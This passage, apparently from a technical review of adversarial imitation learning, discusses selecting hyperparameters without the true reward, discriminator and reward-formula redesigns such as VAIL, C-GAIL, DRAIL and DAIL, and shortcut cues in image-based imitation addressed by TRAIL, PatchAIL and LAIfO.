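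Choosing settings by their average performance over several source tasks worked better than relying on one. But even when Hussenot and colleagues used all the other tasks in the same group, the result was worse than selecting by state distance on the actual task. They therefore recommend state distance when tuning on the actual task is feasible, and see borrowed settings as a way to avoid a new search for every task. They also want researchers to choose settings only by criteria that an imitator could observe, and to compare algorithms by their sensitivity to settings as well as their best scores.

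### Why the discriminator's own numbers mislead

Imitation return's poor result illustrates the problem with selecting hyperparameters by quantities an adversarial method already produces, such as the learned reward, discriminator loss and classification accuracy. Hussenot and colleagues point out that the learned reward keeps changing and that its scale depends on the settings being compared. For example, if three policies imitate the expert perfectly, so that D is 0.5 everywhere, then over 1,000 steps the one trained with GAIL's formula collects 693, the one with AIRL's collects 0, and the one with ln D collects -693.

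Using the same formula throughout does not solve this. A discriminator that has barely learned anything outputs about 0.5 even for a bad policy, giving it a logit of about 0 per step. A better policy scored by a sharper discriminator might get D = 0.3, or -0.85 per step, and look worse. For the same reason, a discriminator accuracy of 50% can mean either that the policy matches the expert or that the discriminator cannot tell good behaviour from bad.

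Zhu and Wang had this problem with a robot policy that succeeded in 26.2% of trials before adversarial training. In an early version, the discriminator's accuracy approached 0.998 and the policy's success rate was 25.4%. Training the discriminator less strongly lowered its accuracy to between 0.7 and 0.8, which looks healthier, but success was still about 26%. A version given only joint positions had an accuracy of about 0.78 and a success rate of 26.2%. Success reached 68.8% with the same discriminator recipe and a policy learning rate 25 times higher. The runs differed in length, so they do not prove that the learning rate was the whole cause, but the discriminator's accuracy did not show that the policy had stalled.

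Discriminator outputs can also change when the policy does not. In the frozen-policy experiment in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, the policy's rewards varied widely as the discriminator kept training. Training a new classifier with identical settings for each finished policy would make the scores more comparable. But if every classifier separates expert data from policy data perfectly, as the discriminator in that experiment did, they all have the same accuracy, and it can't be used to rank the policies.

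### Recent tests of action error

Newer work on selection without reward has concentrated on behavioural cloning for robot arms, where real trials take time but action error can be computed almost instantly. Cowling (2026), *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared held-out error with success in 930 trials of a small arm picking up a ball, using four kinds of policy trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. Lower error generally went with higher success, but only because both improved with more demonstrations. Among policies of the same kind trained on the same demonstrations, error did not predict which would succeed.

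When different kinds of policy were compared, those with lower error tended to succeed less often. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90, where -1 would mean that lower error always goes with higher success. The policies with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials, because the arm almost never left its rest position. The demonstrations began with the operator sitting idle, so a policy that held still matched those frames well. Part of this pattern comes from scoring the policies over different numbers of future steps. But two policies scored over the same 50 steps had nearly equal errors, 4.98 and 5.11, and success rates of 38% and 73%.

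Cowling still considers action error a sound guide to when to stop training, though the study tested only final policies on the robot. For policies that generate actions by gradually removing noise, the training loss on held-out demonstrations is not a substitute for action error. That loss rose from the first saved checkpoint onwards, and stopping there would have left the action error up to 41% higher than at the end of training.

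Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, measured action error only during the decisive parts of a demonstration, such as a grasp, which a vision-language model finds. They also allowed for small differences in timing. Across 27 simulated policies, the rank correlation between error and success, ideally -1, improved from -0.61 to -0.87. When they varied only the amount of training data, ordinary action error ranked the policies almost backwards (+0.90), while their measure reached -0.70. On tasks absent from the training data, the correlation was only -0.69 and the measure did not pick the best policy. They do not present it as a replacement for trials on a robot.

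Both studies score policies on the expert's states, so neither measure captures what happens after the policy makes its own mistakes. A distance between the states the policy visits and those the expert visits would detect an arm that never moves. This distance suits adversarial imitation well because the learner has to run in the environment anyway, but with camera images it requires a representation in which distances are meaningful.

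Despite these alternatives, researchers still tune with the true reward. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) shows that the true reward can also influence results through inherited settings. The experimenters trained on rewards derived from demonstrations, using an algorithm whose published default settings other researchers had tuned for the true reward. On a set of maze tasks, retuning for the derived rewards gave much better results than the defaults.

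Even with a perfect proxy, the search itself would still require many training runs. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (2026) criticizes the standard practice of trying many settings in a simulator and discarding the failed runs, because a system that learns in the real world cannot escape the consequences of its failures. Hussenot and colleagues' simulated users each chose from 25 runs, which for the adversarial method means 25 million environment steps, as many as GAIL originally needed for a single HalfCheetah policy. On a physical robot, borrowed settings may be the only practical option, despite the losses shown in the transfer table.

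## Redesigning the discriminator or the reward formula: VAIL, C-GAIL, DRAIL and DAIL

Tuning an unstable method takes many training runs, and without the environment reward it is hard to tell which run went best. Some researchers have therefore changed the method itself, hoping it will train steadily with less tuning. VAIL, C-GAIL and DRAIL change the discriminator, while DAIL keeps an ordinary one and changes the formula that turns its output into a reward.

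### VAIL: limiting the discriminator's information

A discriminator that perfectly separates expert data from learner data gives the policy little to learn from. *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) prevents this by limiting how much information about each input reaches the final classifier. The imitation version is called VAIL (variational adversarial imitation learning).

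Their discriminator has two parts. An encoder converts a state into a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the program draws a random code z from it. A small classifier then sees only z and outputs D. Training uses the usual classification loss with one constraint:

average KL(code distribution ‖ standard normal) ≤ I

The budget, I, limits how much the codes can reveal about the states. For a code that is a single number, the KL divergence is ½(μ² + σ² - 1 - ln σ²), which grows as the mean μ moves away from 0 or the noise variance σ² shrinks below 1.

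Suppose the encoder gives every expert state a mean of 1 and every learner state a mean of -1, both with a variance of 1. The KL divergence is then 0.5, the limit Peng and colleagues used for imitation. The two distributions overlap, so the best classifier is right only 84% of the time. Reaching 99.9% with the same variance would require means of 3 and -3 and a KL divergence of 4.5, nine times the limit. The overlap also makes the reward change gradually. VAIL computes GAIL's reward from the mean of each state's encoding. The reward is 0.13 for the learner's states, 0.69 for a state encoded halfway between the two groups, and 2.13 for the expert's states.

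To enforce the budget, the program adds β(KL - I) to the discriminator's loss and adjusts the weight β after every update:

β ← max(0, β + α(KL - I))

The step size α is 10⁻⁵. The weight grows while the codes exceed the budget and shrinks when they stay below it. When Peng and colleagues tried fixed weights instead, one that was too small gave the same performance as GAIL, and a large one sped up early learning but led to a worse final policy. Adding noise without a budget was also less effective, because the network can learn features so large that the noise no longer matters. In an experiment with a dance, the discriminator's accuracy came close to 100% under GAIL, even with noise on its inputs, but levelled off at about 80% under VAIL.

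In the main test, a simulated humanoid had to reproduce five skills from motion-capture recordings of people. Each skill had one recording, equivalent to about 100 samples, and the discriminator received only states as input. The table gives the average joint-angle error in radians over three seeds. After a fall, the rest of the episode counts as an error of 3.14.

| Method | Run | Backflip | Dance | Average of all five skills |
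|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 2.63 | 3.01 | 2.93 | 2.87 |
| Earlier adversarial design | 0.52 | 1.33 | 2.61 | 1.55 |
| GAIL with the new network | 0.17 | 0.74 | 1.31 | 0.83 |
| GAIL with noise on the inputs | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| GAIL with a gradient penalty | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| VAIL | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| VAIL with a gradient penalty | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
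| Hand-written reward | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The bottleneck reduced GAIL's average error from 0.83 to 0.33, but a different discriminator network had already reduced it from 1.55 to 0.83, a larger absolute drop. The earlier design, which Peng and colleagues reimplemented from work by Josh Merel and colleagues, uses a standard discriminator. Comparing VAIL only with that design would credit the bottleneck with an improvement that came largely from the network. The new network's weights change with the character's progress through the recording, so it can evaluate the take-off and landing of a backflip differently. Without these changing weights, VAIL still learned to run but did much worse on the dance and the backflip.

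Peng and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison with image generators, tuning the information budget and otherwise keeping another team's published settings. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the bottleneck with a gradient penalty scored 18.1 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better. The gradient penalty alone scored 22.6, and the Wasserstein version (WGAN-GP) scored 19.9. On a collection of celebrity faces, the plain generator scored 7.64, and the version with both the bottleneck and the gradient penalty scored 7.25. They attribute the small difference to the network, which its designers had already tuned for that data. Restraining the discriminator may therefore help less when the rest of the system has already been tuned.

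The bottleneck also helped AIRL learn a transferable reward. In one test, a new policy had to solve a mirrored maze with two internal walls, using a reward learned in the original maze. The average returns over five runs were:

| Reward learned by | Return in the mirrored maze |
|---|---|
| AIRL | -0.2 |
| AIRL with a gradient penalty | -0.1 |
| AIRL with a noisy encoder but no budget | 62 |
| AIRL with the bottleneck | 74 |
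| AIRL with the bottleneck and a gradient penalty | 157 |
| Expert, trained on the true reward | 153 |

The returns with the bottleneck alone had a standard deviation of 39, so the difference between 62 and 74 is weak evidence that the budget itself helps. In a simpler maze, the gradient penalty alone did about as well as the bottleneck. The budget was ten times tighter in the harder maze than in the simpler one, so it may need adjusting for each task, although a budget of 0.5 worked for all five humanoid skills.

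Orsini and colleagues' sweep did not include VAIL's bottleneck among its seven regularizers, so it is unclear whether VAIL would still outperform dropout or spectral normalization if each used its own best settings.

### C-GAIL: damping the oscillation

GAIL's returns often rise and fall during training instead of settling. In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) analyse this with control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to keep changing systems near a target. They describe training as a pair of differential equations, one for the discriminator and one for the policy, and add a term that pulls the discriminator's output towards 0.5.

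A simplified case shows where the oscillation comes from. Take a single state and episodes of one step, and let E be the expert's probability of choosing some action. Write u for D - 0.5 and v for the policy's probability minus E, so both are 0 when the policy matches the expert and the discriminator cannot tell them apart. Close to that point, and without constant terms or an entropy bonus (a reward for varied actions), Luo and colleagues' equations reduce to

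du/dt = -8E·u - 2v

dv/dt = 2u

Suppose the policy chooses the action too rarely, so v is negative. D rises above 0.5, which makes the action more rewarding, and the policy chooses it more often. When the policy reaches the expert's probability, D is still above 0.5, so the policy overshoots. D then falls below 0.5, and the policy chooses the action less often. The term -8E·u damps this oscillation, but only weakly for actions that the expert rarely takes.

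The controller adds -k·u to the first equation, which increases the friction. Solving the equations gives the share of the error that remains after one full oscillation:

| Expert's probability of the action | No controller | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 88% | 17% |

With k = 10 the oscillation disappears, but the error for an action with E = 0.1 shrinks less than half as fast as with k = 1, because D stays so close to 0.5 that the policy gets only a weak signal.

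Real training proceeds in discrete steps, not continuously, and this can turn a slowly fading oscillation into a growing one. If both networks update at the same time and E is 0.01, the oscillation grows once the step size exceeds 0.02. With k = 1, that limit rises to 0.27. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out discrete steps, but in this simplified case their controller helps even more when they are included.

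Luo and colleagues' theory also identifies a problem with the entropy bonus in GAIL's objective. Suppose the policy matches an expert who chooses one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The discriminator outputs 0.5 for both actions, so it favours neither, and the bonus pushes the policy towards 50:50. The perfect match is therefore an equilibrium only without the bonus, which they consider essential for exploration.

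The C-GAIL paper proves that a controlled version of the one-step system settles at the perfect match if it starts close enough. The proof has a sign error in a determinant, which makes its conditions stricter than necessary. With the correct sign, the simplified system above is stable even without a controller, so the controller on the discriminator mainly damps the oscillation faster. The proof also needs a second controller on the policy to cancel the effect of the entropy bonus. This second controller requires the expert's action probabilities, which the learner does not have, so the practical algorithm leaves it out and has no convergence guarantee.

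Only one extra term remains in the discriminator's loss, (k/2)(D - 0.5)², averaged over expert and learner samples. It limits how far D moves from 0.5, whereas a gradient penalty limits how steeply D changes. On a state-action pair that only the expert visits, D can still reach 1 for k up to 2, but with k = 10 the loss is lowest at D = 0.65.

Luo and colleagues added this term to DAC and kept DAC's other settings. The table shows results with four demonstrations and five seeds. The last two columns give the number of gradient updates, in millions, needed to reach 95% of the maximum return.

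| Task | Return, DAC | Return, with controller | Updates, DAC | Updates, with controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,098 ± 63 | 5,102 ± 6 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | 3,521 ± 37 | 3,586 ± 9 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Reacher | -10.6 ± 5.6 | -8.6 ± 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 3,268 ± 1,301 | 4,239 ± 43 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Walker2d | 4,559 ± 303 | 5,913 ± 147 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

The clearest benefit is the smaller spread between runs. Near the end of training, the states the policy visited were also less than half as far from the expert's as DAC's were on all five tasks, so the higher returns came with closer imitation. In a separate test with the library by Gleave and colleagues, except on Ant, plain GAIL already came within about 5% of the expert's return, so there was little room for improvement. The controller still made the spread between runs about five to ten times smaller.

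Results on five Atari games, with ten runs each, were less consistent. The controller raised GAIL's average score on Q\*bert from -7 to 429, where the expert scored 599, and on Hero from 13,943 to 23,913. It slightly lowered the score on Seaquest. On Pong, GAIL scored near 0 with or without the controller, while the expert scored 21.

The controlled version had no obvious tuning advantage, because it inherited settings that other people had chosen for the baselines. Luo and colleagues tried k = 0.1, 1 and 10 with plain GAIL, and each value reduced the oscillation. But the inherited settings may suit DAC poorly. The learning rate started at 10⁻³, above the highest discriminator rate in Orsini and colleagues' sweep (3 × 10⁻⁴), and a high rate makes oscillation more likely. Slower discriminator training might have removed some of the instability without a controller.

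The sweep also included an entropy bonus for the discriminator, which is closely related to the controller. When D is close to 0.5, a bonus with weight w has the same effect as the controller with k = 4w. Four other regularizers did better than this bonus, which is a reason to doubt that the controller would beat a well-tuned alternative. However, nobody has shown that the bonus and the controller behave alike when D is far from 0.5.

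### DRAIL and DiffAIL: scoring by denoising error

An ordinary discriminator can succeed by finding any feature that differs between the two data sets. A diffusion model has the harder task of predicting the random noise added to a sample, which requires it to learn how the parts of a typical sample fit together. Its prediction error is usually low for samples like those it trained on and high for unfamiliar ones, so the error can also serve as a score.

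Chun-Mao Lai and colleagues used this idea in *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2024), which introduced DRAIL. Their model receives a label along with the noisy sample, either "expert" or "learner", and the program measures the error under each label. The discriminator is then

D = sigmoid(error with the learner label - error with the expert label)

where the sigmoid function converts a logit to a probability. If the error is 0.8 with the learner label and 0.2 with the expert label, the logit is 0.6 and D is 0.65. If a sample is simply hard to denoise and both errors are 0.9, D is 0.5. The comparison cancels difficulty that has nothing to do with who produced the sample.

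Generating an image with a diffusion model takes many denoising steps, but computing this score requires only one noisy version of the sample and a prediction under each label. Because the noise is random, the same state-action pair can get a somewhat different reward each time.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *DiffAIL* that an ordinary binary classifier does not learn the expert's distribution accurately, so it may fail to recognize expert-level behaviour when the policy produces it. They train an unconditional diffusion model on state-action pairs and make the model's error part of the discriminator's objective. Because the model uses no labels, the score comes from the size of a single error rather than a comparison of errors under two labels.

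Luo and colleagues ran DiffAIL with a single demonstration and five seeds, both as published and with their controller:

| Task | Expert | DiffAIL | DiffAIL with controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,402 | 3,382 ± 143 | 3,388 ± 41 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,463 | 5,362 ± 97 | 4,837 ± 31 |
| Ant | 4,228 | 5,143 ± 90 | 4,207 ± 37 |
| Walker2d | 6,717 | 6,292 ± 98 | 6,344 ± 34 |

With one demonstration, DiffAIL came within 7% of the expert's return or exceeded it on every task, which is impressive. On HalfCheetah and Ant it scored about 20% above the expert. Adding the controller lowered these two scores but brought the returns on all four tasks closer to the expert's. This is arguably better imitation, though it looks worse if the goal is a higher return. The table does not include an ordinary discriminator under the same conditions, so it cannot show how much the diffusion model contributes.

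*Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) applies DRAIL's discriminator to pairs of successive states instead of state-action pairs and uses GAIL's reward formula. According to its summary of the original DRAIL results, DRAIL provides a more robust reward and overfits less to the demonstrations than a GAN-based discriminator.

*Stack more levels* (2026) uses DRAIL to make Super Mario agents play more like people. The experimenters first trained three agents with hand-written rewards for running, killing enemies or collecting coins. They then added DRAIL's reward to the existing one, using 50 human recordings for each style. When the reward formula is the logit, as in this project, the DRAIL reward is the difference between the two denoising errors.

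An automated search chose each agent's imitation reward weight based on how often the agent's actions matched human actions. The best weights were 1.2, 2.9 and 2.5, so the largest was more than twice the smallest within a single game. This criterion does not require the game's reward, but as a proxy it has the same weaknesses as action error.

### DAIL: evolving the reward formula

GAIL and AIRL turn the discriminator's logit into a reward with formulas that people derived by hand. In October 2025, Chirra and colleagues let a language model search for a better one. The resulting method, DAIL (discovered adversarial imitation learning), uses

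r = 0.5 · sigmoid(ℓ) · (tanh(ℓ) + 1)

where ℓ is the logit. Since sigmoid(ℓ) is D, the formula can also be written as D³ / (D² + (1 - D)²). It compares with GAIL's and AIRL's formulas as follows:

| Logit ℓ | D | GAIL | AIRL | DAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | -4 | 0.00001 |
| -2 | 0.12 | 0.13 | -2 | 0.002 |
| -1 | 0.27 | 0.31 | -1 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1 | 0.64 |
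| 2 | 0.88 | 2.13 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 4.02 | 4 | 0.98 |

DAIL's reward always lies between 0 and 1. It is almost zero for poor behaviour, rises quickly around a logit of 0, and levels off where the expert visits a state-action pair much more often than the policy does. When episodes can end early, DAIL therefore gives a poor policy less reward for surviving than GAIL does. Unlike AIRL, it also gives the policy no incentive to end the episode.

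The search began with the four standard formulas and ran for ten generations:

1. The program picked 20 random pairs of formulas from the current population.
2. It showed each pair to the language model GPT-4.1-mini, as code with scores, and asked for a new formula that might do better.
3. It trained policies with each new formula, using 16 seeds, and measured the Wasserstein distance between their behaviour and the expert's.
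4. It kept the ten formulas with the smallest distances.

The search tested 200 candidates in three hours, all on MinAtar's miniature Space Invaders. It scored each candidate using only the demonstrations, so it avoided the common mistake of tuning an imitation method with the environment reward.

On Space Invaders, DAIL's distance to the expert was 20% smaller than GAIL's and its normalized return 12.5% higher. These figures are biased in DAIL's favor because it was selected as the best of 200 trials, so the results on other tasks are more informative. Chirra and colleagues tested two more MinAtar games, Asterix and Breakout, and five of the usual robot tasks in Brax, a simulator that runs on graphics processors. All formulas used the same ten thinned demonstrations per task, 16 seeds, PPO settings and gradient penalty.

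DAIL scored 0.66 on Asterix and 1.01 on Breakout, compared with 0.52 and 0.85 for GAIL. On the robot tasks, its mean score was significantly higher than those of the four standard formulas, but its median was slightly below AIRL's, and AIRL was better on Reacher. Its chance of beating each of the four on a randomly chosen robot task was above 50%. DAIL's score of 1.65 on Hopper raises its mean considerably but also means the policy did not reproduce the expert closely.

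The squared Hellinger distance, another known measure of how far apart two distributions are, gives a reward of √(ρ_E/ρ_π) - 1. This reward did as well as DAIL on the five robots, with an average score of 1.02 to DAIL's 1.00. It scored about zero on both games, probably because, like AIRL's formula, it gives poor behaviour negative rewards. Adding 1 would make every reward positive, but Chirra and colleagues did not test this. DAIL's advantage over the Hellinger formula may therefore come more from the sign of the reward than from its shape.

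### Why DAIL might train more steadily

Besides the lower noise from ignoring near-random play, Chirra and colleagues suggest that DAIL's bounded reward makes reinforcement learning more stable.

They tested the formula's two factors, sigmoid(ℓ) and 0.5 · (tanh(ℓ) + 1), separately on Space Invaders. DAIL did best and the plain sigmoid worst. All three formulas lie between 0 and 1, so the bound alone cannot explain the difference. The ranking matches how little reward each formula gives poor behaviour. At a logit of -1.8, the sigmoid gives 0.14, the tanh version 0.03 and DAIL 0.004.

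They also measured how random the policy's actions were while it learned HalfCheetah. Under DAIL, the randomness fell nearly to the level of a PPO policy trained on the true reward, while under GAIL it stayed higher. They take this as a sign that DAIL gives a clearer learning signal. But a policy can also become confident in the wrong actions, so this measurement supports their explanation only when combined with DAIL's higher scores.

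According to Chirra and colleagues, the discovered formula has no theoretical guarantee because it does not correspond to a valid f-divergence. An f-divergence is a measure of the difference between two distributions built from a convex function f, and the KL and Jensen-Shannon divergences are examples. Their own derivation suggests that DAIL does have one. It turns any such f into the reward -f′(x), where x = ρ_π/ρ_E. With an ideal discriminator, DAIL's formula becomes

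r = 1 / ((1 + x)(1 + x²))

This falls steadily as x rises, so f′ rises and f is convex. DAIL therefore has the same kind of justification as GAIL and depends on the same assumption of an ideal discriminator.

### Did the baselines get a fair chance?

Only DAIL was chosen to suit the PPO and discriminator settings that all the formulas shared. The search kept those settings fixed and selected the formula that worked best with them on Space Invaders. GAIL might have done better with other settings.

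A separate test with different regularizers gives some idea of how much this matters. It used the three MinAtar games and regularizer settings from Orsini and colleagues. The last two columns below exclude Space Invaders, the game used in the search.

| Regularizer | DAIL, all three games | GAIL, all three games | DAIL, two unseen games | GAIL, two unseen games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
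| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Spectral normalization | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

With the gradient penalty used in the main comparison, DAIL leads GAIL by 0.15 on the unseen games. With the best regularizer for each formula, the lead shrinks to 0.06. GAIL without a regularizer beats DAIL with the gradient penalty on those games, so the regularizer can matter as much as the formula. Choosing the best regularizer after seeing the scores favours both methods.

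Other results suggest that the formula works beyond the set-up in which it was found. The robot experiments used different PPO settings and larger networks than the search did, and DAIL also beat GAIL on Space Invaders with A2C, another reinforcement learning algorithm. A second search on Space Invaders produced formulas with similar shapes, and one of the five best formulas from a search on Breakout was exactly twice DAIL's.

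The language model's contribution is harder to judge. With the same budget of 200 evaluations, a conventional evolutionary method found an irregular formula that did worse than DAIL on Space Invaders and on five of the seven other tasks, but on Asterix it scored 1.27 to DAIL's 0.66. Searching on one game can therefore miss a formula that works much better on another. Chirra and colleagues propose searching across many environments at once and letting the formula change during training.

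## Discriminators that learn the wrong cue: TRAIL and imitation from images

VAIL, C-GAIL, DRAIL and DAIL help only if expert and learner data differ because of behaviour, but camera images often differ for other reasons. If the expert's recordings are brighter, have a different background or show a newer-looking arm, the discriminator can classify them as the expert's from a single frame, whatever the robot is doing. A cue that separates the two data sets but has nothing to do with the task is called a shortcut.

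Suppose the discriminator's logit is the sum of a task part, which is 2 when the robot holds a block and -2 when it does not, and a shortcut part, which is -6 on every image from the learner. GAIL's formula then gives a reward of 0.018 for holding the block and 0.0003 for not holding it. Without the shortcut, the rewards would be 2.13 and 0.13, so the shortcut reduces the benefit of holding the block from 2.0 to 0.018. AIRL's formula would keep the full difference of 4, but only if the discriminator has learned the task part. The shortcut alone already brings the classification loss on a learner image down to 0.0025, so learning about the block would barely reduce the loss further.

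Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) argue in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* that this gets worse as the policy improves. Early on, clumsy behaviour is enough to identify the learner. Once the policy acts like the expert, only cues unrelated to the task still separate the two, so the reward stops carrying information about the task and performance falls. Image generators are less exposed to this problem because they control every pixel and can remove such cues, whereas a robot cannot change the lighting or where the objects stood at the start.

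### How a discriminator memorized the blocks

Żołna and colleagues used two simulated robot arms, a Jaco and a Sawyer, on tasks such as lifting a block, stacking and insertion. For each task, people operated the arm to record 100 demonstrations. The discriminator took single frames as input, without the expert's actions, and GAIL's formula converted its output into a reward. They trained the policy off-policy with D4PG, using a replay buffer that also held the demonstrations. Each episode lasted 200 steps and scored one point for every step on which the task was solved, so the scores below reflect speed as well as success.

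"Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested GAIL on a version of the lifting task with two extra blocks that the robot could ignore. The blocks badly hurt GAIL's performance because its discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorizing their starting positions in all 100 demonstrations.

Two tests support this explanation. GAIL did much better when training episodes started with block positions copied from the demonstrations, so that the positions no longer identified the expert. Żołna and colleagues also recorded 25 extra demonstrations that the discriminator never trained on. D approached 1 on the training demonstrations but stayed below 0.5 on the extra ones, so the discriminator classed unseen expert behaviour as the learner's.

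The TRAIL paper also measured how much a policy can learn from a pure shortcut: a reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every learner frame. The policy can still learn something because the demonstrations in its buffer carry positive rewards. This policy reached about half of TRAIL's score on plain lifting but scored less than 5 points with the extra blocks. As with DAC's untrained discriminator, a moderate score on an easy task does not prove that the reward contains information about the learner's behaviour.

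General regularizers do not solve the problem. Spectral normalization, the best regularizer in the sweep by Orsini and colleagues, was only slightly better than plain GAIL here and still failed with the extra blocks. The discriminator needs block positions as input to classify whether the robot has lifted the right block, and limiting its slope does not separate that block from the two irrelevant ones.

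### Unlearning what the first frames give away

TRAIL (task-relevant adversarial imitation learning) uses data that contain the shortcuts but almost no behaviour. In the first ten frames of an episode, the robot has hardly moved. If the discriminator can tell the expert's opening frames from the learner's, it must be using something other than skill. With G as the usual classification objective, TRAIL trains the discriminator to maximize

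G(frames from whole episodes) - c · G(opening frames)

Subtracting G reverses the training on the opening frames, lowering D on the expert's frames and raising it on the learner's. The switch c keeps this reversal on (c = 1) while the discriminator correctly classifies at least half of a balanced sample of opening frames, and turns it off (c = 0) when accuracy drops below that chance level. An ignored block usually stays where it is, so a feature that identifies it in frame 5 also identifies it in frame 150. Unlearning the feature early in the episode should therefore remove it later as well.

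The constraint can only stop the discriminator from using shortcuts that appear in the chosen frames, although nobody has to list them in advance. If human operators tend to pause after grasping a block, for example, the opening frames do not show this habit, so the discriminator can still use it. Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that suitable frames could be hard or impossible to find if the differences change over time. They also tried generating purposeless frames by running a random policy in both the expert's and the learner's settings. This worked about as well as using opening frames, but it requires access to the expert's setting. Performance varied little with 1 to 20 opening frames and gradually fell with more.

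The constraint can also be applied when the learner collects no new data. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applies it to fixed recordings, comparing the first ten steps of the demonstrations with the first ten of the unlabelled episodes.

### Ending episodes before the learner succeeds

TRAIL also stops training episodes early. Suppose the task is solved in 30% of the expert's frames. Once the policy matches this, an ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, and a trained one can reduce its loss further only by using shortcuts. If TRAIL stops most of the learner's episodes around the moment of success, so that solved frames make up only 1% of the learner's data, the ideal discriminator's output D is 0.97 on solved frames and 0.41 on the others. The GAIL rewards are then 3.43 and 0.53, so success still earns a clearly higher reward.

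Stopping episodes early gives up exact matching of the expert's occupancy measure, since the learner's data no longer show what the full policy would do. That may be worthwhile for tasks that are either solved or not. The program restarts an episode when D has spent ten steps in a row above its median for the episode so far. In a separate test, agents trained with this rule reached human performance on all three tasks. Stopping at a fixed step could also work very well, but no single step suited every task.

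### Results against GAIL and cloning

TRAIL reached the expert's level on each of four tasks without deliberately added distractions. Behavioural cloning partly solved lifting but did not solve the other three. Plain GAIL failed on all four in the main comparison, although the paper elsewhere calls its lifting performance satisfactory. GAIL with early stopping did worse than TRAIL on every task and failed completely at insertion. A policy trained on the true reward, with the same demonstrations in its buffer, solved only lifting, because that reward is zero until the robot succeeds.

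Changing the gripper's colour from light to dark also hurt GAIL with early stopping, but not TRAIL. The next table separates the effect of the constraint from that of data augmentation, using the approximate best score in the first 12 hours of training. The augmentation randomly changes the images' brightness, contrast and colour, crops and rotates them, adds noise and sometimes hides a camera.

| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without |
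|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Lifting | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lifting with extra blocks | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Lifting with extra blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

With the extra blocks, the constraint raised the score from 30 to 180, but TRAIL also failed without augmentation. Augmentation keeps the discriminator from memorizing individual images, but it requires the designer to know which changes are harmless. It cannot hide the position of an irrelevant block without also hiding the position of the relevant one. On plain lifting, early stopping and augmentation were enough, and the constraint brought no further gain.

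### Scoring an image in patches

PatchAIL, the method in *Visual Imitation Learning with Patch Rewards* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2023), limits how much of an image the discriminator can use for each judgement. It splits an 84 × 84 image into a 39 × 39 grid of overlapping patches, each 22 pixels wide, classifies each patch and averages the rewards. A one-pixel cue falls inside at most 121 of the 1,521 patches, or 8%, so it can dominate the average only if those patches get extreme scores.

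On Finger Spin, a DeepMind Control Suite task, the best PatchAIL variant scored 943 after a million steps, compared with 976 for the expert. An ordinary discriminator given the same images scored 547 halfway through but only 110 at the end, which is consistent with the discriminator relying more on shortcuts as the policy improves. Across all seven tasks, this PatchAIL variant's total return was 35% higher than the ordinary discriminator's. The paper reports a larger average gain, 131%, because it averages the percentage gains on each task, including 757% on Finger Spin.

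Patches also require more computation. *Visual Imitation Learning with Calibrated Contrastive Representation* (2024) found that PatchAIL needed nearly twice GAIL's training time and memory on a pole-balancing task. PatchAIL assumes that expert and learner share the same scene. A difference in lighting affects every patch, so averaging over patches cannot reduce its effect.

### Judging learned features instead of pixels

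Another repair gives the discriminator a short list of learned features instead of the image. Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2023), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information*, call their version LAIfO. An encoder network turns a few successive frames into a feature vector z, and the discriminator compares pairs of successive vectors. The encoder learns together with the critic, so it keeps information that helps predict future reward.

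They prove that if the true reward depends only on successive states, the gap between the expert's and the learner's return is at most

(2R / (1 - γ)) · TV

R is the largest possible reward in a step, γ is the discount, and TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of feature pairs, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.05 allows a gap of up to 10. The proof assumes that the features contain everything the frames reveal about the true state, and that the expert and learner act in the same environment.

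LAIfO matched the best existing performance on the DeepMind Control Suite and used less computation than working on pixels. But the critic only encourages the encoder to keep useful information, and nothing in the encoder's training removes a difference in lighting between the two cameras. Liu and colleagues also warn that the discriminator and the critic depend on each other through the shared encoder, which can make early training unstable.

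C-LAIfO, from Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2024), in *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning*, adds a contrastive loss that trains the encoder to ignore chosen differences. The program makes two altered copies of each clip, for example with different brightness. For every copy, the loss is

-ln [ exp(similarity to its partner / η) / sum of exp(similarity / η) over all other copies ]

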